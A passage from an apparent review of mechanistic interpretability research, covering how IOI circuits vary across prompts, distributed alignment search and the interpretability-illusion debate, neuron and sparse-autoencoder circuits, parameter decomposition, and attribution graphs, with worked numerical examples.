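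GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, with no clear division by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many small groups that followed the wording. Gemma-2-2B's circuits showed neither pattern clearly. The groups were generally clearer when comparing edges than when comparing components, and clearest when comparing channels.

To see what separates GPT-2's two groups, they took the most typical circuit from each and compared the signals arriving at each head. They used cosine similarity, which ranges from 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, through 0 for unrelated directions, to −1 for opposite directions. Head 5.9 received nearly the same signals in both circuits. But at head 9.9, one of the name movers, the similarity was negative on the destination side and near zero on the source side.

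The typical prompt with the subject first is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is interpreted as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes a matching signal at the final "to". Because the signals match, head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" and copies the name to the output. In ordinary text, the strongest examples of this match include the "2" in "arr1, arr2" and the y of paired coordinates, both from computer code. These examples make the interpretation fairly convincing.

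When the indirect object comes first, a typical prompt is "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". "Justin" is not the second item of anything, so the signal for a second item can't pick out the answer. Head 9.9 receives other signals, with vaguer descriptions such as "structural or sequence-completing token". It also responds to a match between proper-noun signals. Five MLP blocks and one head mark "Justin" as a proper noun, and the final "to" carries the same mark. ACC++ traces only the causes of attention, so it can't explain why the MLP blocks write this mark.

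Head 9.9 therefore copies the indirect object on both prompts but uses different cues to find it. However, a stronger language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the descriptions in this comparison, and they did not go through the scoring test. Different heads can also receive nearly the same information, as head 3.2 in one circuit receives almost the same destination signal as head 4.7 in the other.

Separate groups can also have similar circuits. In Pythia, prompts with "working at the store" and prompts with "commuting to the station" are in different groups, but their typical circuits are nearly the same. One difference is that head 4.5 is active at an additional position in the "commuting" prompts, perhaps because they contain "to" twice.

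### The same heads in four languages

Translation changes the words much more than a new template does. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. The heads and MLP blocks that appeared were mostly the same in all four languages. The signals grouped first by name order, then, within each order, by language. In Gemma-2-2B, the signals grouped only by language.

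The researchers then compared the average distance between two languages' circuits with standard measures of how different the languages are. In mGPT the correlation was 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for family relationship, and in Gemma it was 0.80 and 0.84. But four languages give only six pairs, and three of the languages are Romance, so a high correlation could arise just because English differs from the other three. The study therefore provides weaker evidence for a general link between circuit distance and linguistic distance than for heads recurring across languages while their signals change.

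### Distributed alignment search

ACC++ takes its directions from the model's weights, and researchers interpret them afterwards. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a researcher first proposes an algorithm with a variable in it, such as "which of the two names comes first", and the method then searches for a subspace that plays the role of that variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS because a variable need not correspond to any single neuron or group of neurons.

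DAS uses interchange interventions on part of a vector. Let h_b be an internal state on a base prompt, h_s the same state on a source prompt, and P a matrix whose columns are the directions of the subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The new state is

h = h_b + P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)

The vector h takes the source prompt's value inside the subspace and keeps the base prompt's value outside it. In effect, DAS rotates the vector until the subspace lines up with a few coordinates, swaps those coordinates and rotates back. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts the rotation so that, after the swap, the model gives the answer the algorithm would give if its variable had been swapped. The score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm agree.

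Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for rotation with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units are a copy of the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. If h₁ represented p, replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should make the answer true, but the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays false. Rotating the hidden units back by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate coordinates. Swapping p there and rotating again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the answer becomes true.

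DAS reached 100% interchange accuracy on a task of judging whether two pairs of symbols are alike in the same way. It also reached 100% on a language task, for a variable representing whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace it found for this variable consisted of two parts that stored the identities of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the perfect score didn't show that the model had computed the relation at that point.

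The basic method requires the researcher to choose the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns this number as well.

### The interpretability illusion

A subspace can pass an interchange test even if the model never uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The third unit does the copying. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second could affect the output but is dormant (always 0).

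Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch works because variation in the disconnected unit activates the dormant one, even though neither unit normally carries the input to the output.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to look for a single direction that represents which name comes first in an IOI sentence, once inside the MLP block of layer 8 and once in the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP block plays almost no part in the known IOI circuit. Its hidden state has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. For the residual stream, they treated the part that does not affect the name movers' queries as disconnected.

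| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state of the MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 47% | 4% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 14% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| Learned residual direction | 141% | 75% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the whole block slightly increased it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of its effect. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. The residual direction passed the same checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is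 most sensitive, and the S-inhibition heads write to it.

Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject DAS. They conclude that a successful swap needs further evidence, especially inside an MLP block.

If changing one residual direction at the end of the sentence can make the model treat one name order as the other, the two groups of GPT-2 circuits may reflect two values of a single variable rather than two mechanisms. The negative similarity at head 9.9 fits this reading. The near-zero similarity on the source side fits it less well, because a simple change of sign would make both similarities negative.

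### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the inventors of DAS, first object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for the illusion also rejects good directions. In the copying network, the third unit is the obvious right answer, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because changes of −0.4 and 0.8 in the second and third units cancel at the output. Patching only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

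That figure assumes the remainder isn't rescaled. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching, which makes the output 5 again. Rescaling therefore reduces the problem, although the reply states that it would make it worse. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden state, and every remainder points along it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. The results for GPT-2, where the MLP block's output has 768 dimensions, are more informative.

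The second objection concerns the evidence from real models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find any structure, not as a misleading success. A large relative change in logit difference can have little effect on the output. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one behaviour, so one that consistently removes half of the logit difference would be an important finding if it were real.

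Makelov and colleagues had also trained directions to change a recalled fact, such as a landmark's city, using a single pair of facts for each direction. The reply objects that this training can produce a direction that just returns the source prompt's answer. A fair test would train a direction on many examples and evaluate it on others. This objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used separate test data.

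Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the IOI search and obtained almost the same numbers, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. They also trained a direction inside each head of layer 8 separately, and every one scored about 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, stayed below 20% even together. The variable seems to be spread over many heads and to become a single usable direction only when their outputs add up in the residual stream.

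The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. The reply treats a pathway that an intervention can switch on as a fact about the network worth discovering. That is reasonable if the goal is to learn how the model responds to interventions, but a pathway that ordinary prompts never activate can't explain how the model answers them.

### Mappings that can fit anything

DAS allows only rotations, which are linear. The general theory behind it, causal abstraction, also allows non-linear mappings between internal states and an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, an unrestricted mapping can align any network with any algorithm.

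The main condition is that different inputs produce different internal states. Each state then contains all the information in the input, so a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute the algorithm's variable itself, swap it, and convert the result into a state that leads to the desired output. The researcher then attributes the mapping's computation to the network. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on IOI with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task.

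They call the consequence a dilemma. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this result but may miss variables that a model stores non-linearly, and without the restriction there is no principled limit on how complex the mapping may be. It is unclear how much the restriction would miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points to non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, but reports no known example of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores this way.

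Linearity alone is not enough, as the MLP direction shows. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) therefore also compares each learned subspace with random ones, checks whether two subspaces affect different behaviours, and tests each subspace on types of problem not used to find it.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 table, replacing the learned residual direction flips 75% of the answers, but replacing the entire residual vector flips only 55%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such excesses are common and come largely from the way DAS is trained. If a state is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. The usual training objective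 favours such a part because it keeps rewarding a larger effect.

The researchers tested this on the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. With the usual objective, DAS directions had median effects 1.6 to 3.0 times that size, depending on the model. Changing only the objective, so that training aimed for the effect of replacing the prompt, brought the result within 3% of that effect at the median.

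In earlier layers, much of the excess runs through attention. One prompt is a movie review containing "I cherished it". At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of a small Qwen model, swapping the whole state had 9% of the effect on the answer that replacing the prompt had, while swapping only a DAS direction had 86%. Freezing later attention patterns reduced the direction's effect to 9%.

The geometry behind the illusion also explains how this can happen. Suppose the state changes by (4, 0) between two prompts, and a later head's attention score depends on the state's dot product with (0, 2). Swapping the whole state leaves the score unchanged, because 4 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. Swapping only the component along the direction halfway between the two axes changes the state by (2, 2), which raises the score by 4. The later head then attends to a token it would otherwise have ignored.

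Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect even though swapping the whole state, alone or together with another part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole state beside every learned effect, and repeating the measurement with attention frozen. This comparison tests only the size of an effect. The residual direction in GPT-2 also has a larger effect than the whole state, but the other evidence for it is good.

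### Learned subspaces on new templates

Makelov and colleagues tested both of their IOI directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. The residual direction's 75% was measured on these sentences, so it is good evidence that one direction can carry the same information across unseen wordings. But the MLP direction also kept its effect on them. Success on new templates shows that a direction didn't merely memorize the training sentences, but it could still work through a dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise found that on held-out IOI templates with two names, DAS directions still exceeded the effect of replacing the prompt in all 13 models tested.

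Some learned subspaces fail even on new problems of the same kind. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition in two versions of a model. The subspaces learned from 1,024 pairs of problems took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions. On 64 new pairs, swapping the subspace values between paired problems gave the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The models may not store the carry as one variable that can be swapped, or the search may have failed to find it.

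The IOI result may also be easier to achieve in GPT-2 Small than in other models, because the ACC++ circuits there depend on name order and hardly at all on wording. Pythia-160M would be a harder case because its circuits fall into groups by wording. One could train a direction in a middle layer on one group of wordings and test it on another, both with attention free and with it frozen, using the whole-state swap as a reference.

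## Neurons and learned features as the units of a circuit

A name mover can use different cues on different prompts and still count as the same node in a circuit. An MLP block can hide even more variation, because it contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream at a position. It then adds to the stream a fixed output vector, set by the weights, scaled by that activation. A circuit made of neurons is more precise than one made of whole blocks, but it may hold for fewer prompts.

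### Reuse and the specificity gap

Li and Subramani compared circuits made of heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of neurons. They used five models of up to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each task they took 1,000 prompts and found a circuit C_i for every prompt by keeping the top-scoring 10% of units. The task circuit S contains the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of a per-prompt circuit that S covers:

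reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Suppose four prompts have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, E} and {A, C, F}. A, B and C each appear at least twice, so S = {A, B, C}. It covers all of the first circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so the reuse is 75%.

The specificity gap is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task from removing that task's circuit than from removing another task's circuit. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 50 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by an average of 30 points, the gap is 20 points.

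Li and Subramani scored the units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). RelP also multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it treats the attention weights and the normalization as constants when computing the gradient. The last column of the table shows how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the task circuit than from ablating a random set of units of the same size and make-up, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

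| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap | Extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 56% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 11% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 49% |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 50% |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt but are hardly specific to a task, while the neuron circuits are task-specific but hardly recur. This difference remained when the researchers ablated activations by setting them to their means instead of zero.

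### Blocks that every task needs

Large units show high reuse partly because there are so few of them. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so the top 10% of its components is 24. On addition, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks. Any two selections of 24 from 26 blocks share at least 22, so reuse would be high regardless of what the prompts had in common. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the task circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

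Each MLP block in Gemma-2-2B contains 9,216 neurons. Addition could depend on some of them and IOI on others, and the block would still count as the same component in both circuits. Ablating the block removes both sets, which would explain why ablating one task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating another's.

Circuits can also reuse many of the same components and still have the low edge overlap that Wu and colleagues found between sentence templates. For example, suppose components A, B, C and D are in order of layer. If one prompt uses the edges A → B and C → D, and another uses A → C and B → D, their circuits contain the same four components but share no edges. Li and Subramani's measure would give both prompts the same circuit, because they select components and then include all the edges between them.

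The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Attention may explain part of the disagreement between the methods, because EAP-IG scores include a component's effect on where a later head attends and RelP scores do not.

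### Thousands of neurons per prompt

The low reuse of neurons also depends on the cutoff. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 neurons, so the top 10% is about 24,000 on each prompt. The task circuits averaged 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Yet ablating them with EAP-IG removed 57% of the model's accuracy beyond the loss from ablating a random set. The recurring neurons therefore matter a great deal, and many of the other 22,000 or so may hardly matter. If so, which of these neurons make the top 10% could change from prompt to prompt without any important change in the computation.

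Li and Subramani also found low reuse at smaller cutoffs, but even the smallest, 1%, keeps about 2,400 neurons per prompt. Weighting each neuron by its score would show how much of the total effect comes from the recurring neurons.

Neuron circuits may also appear task-specific because of the prompts' format. An addition prompt reads "Compute: 47 + 63 =", and a logic prompt begins with "Evaluate:". A neuron that responds to "Compute:" would appear in the circuits for addition prompts but not in the others. Only the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark, had neuron circuits that overlapped much. The colour questions are also multiple choice, but their circuit shared almost no neurons with those two, so the answer format alone can't explain the pattern. Ablating the addition neurons on sums written in words would better test whether they are involved in addition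 itself.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers turned to learned features because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. The overlaps cause little interference if each feature is rarely active.

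A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal state h as a long list z of mostly zeros, then rebuild the state from the list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero or keeps only the largest. Training makes ĥ close to h. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction.

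Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma-2-2B with published SAEs for the residual stream after each layer. The features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. By comparison, at least 91% of a circuit of heads and MLP blocks recurred on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons, and about zero for heads and MLP blocks. An SAE with four times as many features did not raise reuse.

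The feature circuits did as much damage as the neuron circuits with a tenth as many units, 226 compared with 2,242. This is the study's best argument for features, but much of the difference in size comes from the cutoffs. For neurons, the researchers kept 10% of all those in the model. For features, they kept 10% of the roughly 1,100 to 3,100 per prompt whose activation differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. Neuron circuits a tenth of the size might also do as much damage.

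IOI shows why small units may not recur across prompts. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison is uneven because the second ablation removed several times as many features. The conclusion is still plausible, since a feature for "Mary" should not be active in a sentence about Jack and Kelly.

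A head that copies names can do the same job in both sentences, so low reuse of features doesn't rule out a fixed procedure. Similarly, the heads that Tang and colleagues traced could apply one procedure to new symbols. Describing the procedure in terms of features would require a rule with a variable in it, such as "raise the feature for whichever name occurs only once", which a list of features can't express.

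### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons partly because earlier comparisons with SAEs used the wrong vector, the one that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. When they used the neurons' activations inside the block instead, their circuits were about a hundred times smaller. They suggest that this is because the block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages a feature to line up with a single neuron, while nothing comparable encourages features to line up with the coordinates of the block's output.

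They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using four sentence patterns and 300 pairs of sentences for each. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on new sentences, and ablating those neurons did nearly as much damage as ablating every neuron. About 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. Neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits of the same quality.

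These circuits are smaller than complete explanations would be because they contain only neurons, and the attention heads keep running in the test. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. They found a separate circuit for each sentence pattern. Testing whether the same neurons work across wordings would require running the circuit for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars" on phrases like "The athlete that the managers like".

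They also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. The other 234 neurons remain unexplained. The researchers also chose the strength of each intervention separately.

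One neuron from the "say a capital" group gives better evidence of a stable role. Its automatically generated description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues varied its activation on 50 questions about different states. For most of the questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The questions all had the same form, so the experiment shows that the neuron's role holds across states but doesn't test whether it holds for other wordings.

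### What a neuron does when it is active

Other recent work examines whether a neuron has one job wherever it is active. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its evidence for superposition, and that most apparent mixtures are chains of related meanings. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so it can add or subtract its output vector, and Cammarata counts the positive and negative poles separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job and 7% had two related ones. These shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

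Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions can predict what a neuron does. Given a description, a language model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages in which the neuron fires from random text. This is a fairly easy test for a neuron that responds to a narrow topic. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

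A neuron's inputs can also look less coherent than its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It makes "John" more likely in both contexts. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and a neuron's output vector kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

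If these results hold up, researchers could describe a neuron once and use the description on many prompts. They would still have to work out which neurons matter on each prompt, and there can be many. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

The number of neurons needed also grows with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.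 These counts are far higher than the 200 neurons that sufficed for verb agreement because they cover the model's whole prediction, not just the choice between two verb forms.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Neurons have a practical advantage over learned features because anyone who examines the same model finds the same neurons. An SAE's features depend partly on the random seed used to initialize its training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

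Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that don't reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different seed. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

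The figure may be higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study because the dictionary was smaller or the model was different. The type of SAE also affects stability. The most common design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of active features. An older design that penalizes large activations had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the model's states less accurately. More training helped only up to a point, since about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

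Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The unstable features differ from run to run, but together they occupy much the same subspace. For example, one SAE might cover a plane with three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can build every vector in the plane from positive amounts of its features. But the closest features in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as reappearing. The researchers reproduced this pattern with artificial data, though they don't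 claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

A circuit made of such features could change with the SAE's seed even if the prompt and the model stayed the same. Researchers can reduce this risk by training several SAEs and keeping the features that reappear, or by treating a group of unstable features as one subspace. A feature can have a readable description and still be unstable. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced features whose descriptions scored well, but hardly any reappeared across seeds.

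### Parameter decomposition

Neurons and SAE features both describe a model's activations, which change with every input. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead, which are the same for every input, and then asks which parts of them each input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts and a small remainder:

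W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

For an input vector x, part c contributes (v_cᵀx) u_c, which is u_c scaled by how far x points along v_c. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced these simple parts because an earlier method, in which every part spanned all of the model's matrices, required too much computing power.

A second network, trained alongside the parts, gives each one a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A part with g = 1 must stay, while a part with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. Training keeps the importances as low as possible while checking that such removals don't change the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) therefore treats a part as a mechanism consisting of the direction it reads, the direction it writes, and the rule for when it matters. Only a part's importance and the size of its contribution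 vary with the input.

Many circuit tests remove everything outside the circuit at once. Bushnaq and colleagues require that the output survive the removal of any combination of unimportant parts. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes everything together would count both as unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 3, so both count as important under the stricter rule. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method tries random ones and searches for the most damaging ones.

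They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 active parts, of which the model used an average of 205 per token. In attention layers, a part typically spanned several heads, so a circuit made of heads would split it. Some parts seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether x pointed along v_c or against it, like the two poles of a neuron.

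The decomposition is still approximate. When the researchers kept only the parts with some importance, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The output was also much less robust than the ideal requires. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant parts, the output's KL divergence from the original model's was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but a gap this large means that many of these parts can matter in some combination.

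Reuse and the specificity gap would also be useful measures for these parts. On IOI, one could check whether the parts that select the answer recur when the names change. The SAE features in Gemma-2-2B apparently did not recur when the names changed.

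## Attribution graphs, which hold attention fixed

An attribution graph traces how the features active on a single prompt lead to one another and to the answer. Its nodes are mainly the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens, and its edges measure how much each node directly adds to later ones. Because Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed, the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of a sentence, but not why a head attended to "Dallas".

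### Replacing the MLP blocks

SAE features describe the model's state before and after an MLP block. The block is nonlinear, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one changes with the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the block with sparse features trained to produce the block's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to give input-independent descriptions of circuits through MLP blocks.

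Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the CLT's estimate of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalizes active features and errors in ŷ.

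A concept that the model strengthens over several layers may need only one CLT feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced this path to features in layer 1.

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was about 22%. When a CLT replaced all the MLP blocks in a smaller, 18-layer model, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts excluded cases where the original was wrong or very confident.

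### Building a graph for one prompt

To explain a particular answer, the researchers need a closer match, so they build a local replacement model that is correct for one prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalization divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the CLT, and fix the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values.
3. Add an error node at each layer and token for the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate.

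Suppose an MLP block writes 10 units in some direction and the CLT writes 8. The error node supplies the other 2. With these corrections, the local model gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

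edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

The weight w adds up every linear path from what s writes to what t reads, including paths through the OV halves of attention heads. The target's incoming edges sum to its value before the threshold is applied. For example, if two features contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6, and an error node contributes 0.1, the total is 1.5, and the target is active if its threshold is below that.

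A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They multiply these shares along every path to the output, add up the results, and keep the nodes and edges with the most influence. The default setting removes about 90% of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

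Researchers then group related features by hand. When the 18-layer model completes the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to different uses of "digital". Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers put all three in one group. On another prompt, the same features might belong in different groups.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features promote Texas features, while features for the word "capital" promote features for naming a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital then promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas.

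To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

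The changes in the answer are better evidence than the changes in other features, because the intervention fixes the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and within that range the direct effects on other features have to agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed during their interventions, so their results exclude any effect that suppressing a feature would normally have on where later heads attend.

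The swap shows that features for two states can play the same role in one sentence pattern. Arora and colleagues found a similar chain in Llama using neurons, so identifying the Texas step doesn't require a CLT. But the evidence from Haiku comes from one short factual prompt and a few variants.

### Local graphs and global weights

A graph combines quantities that change with the prompt and quantities that don't. Apart from normalization, its weights have the form

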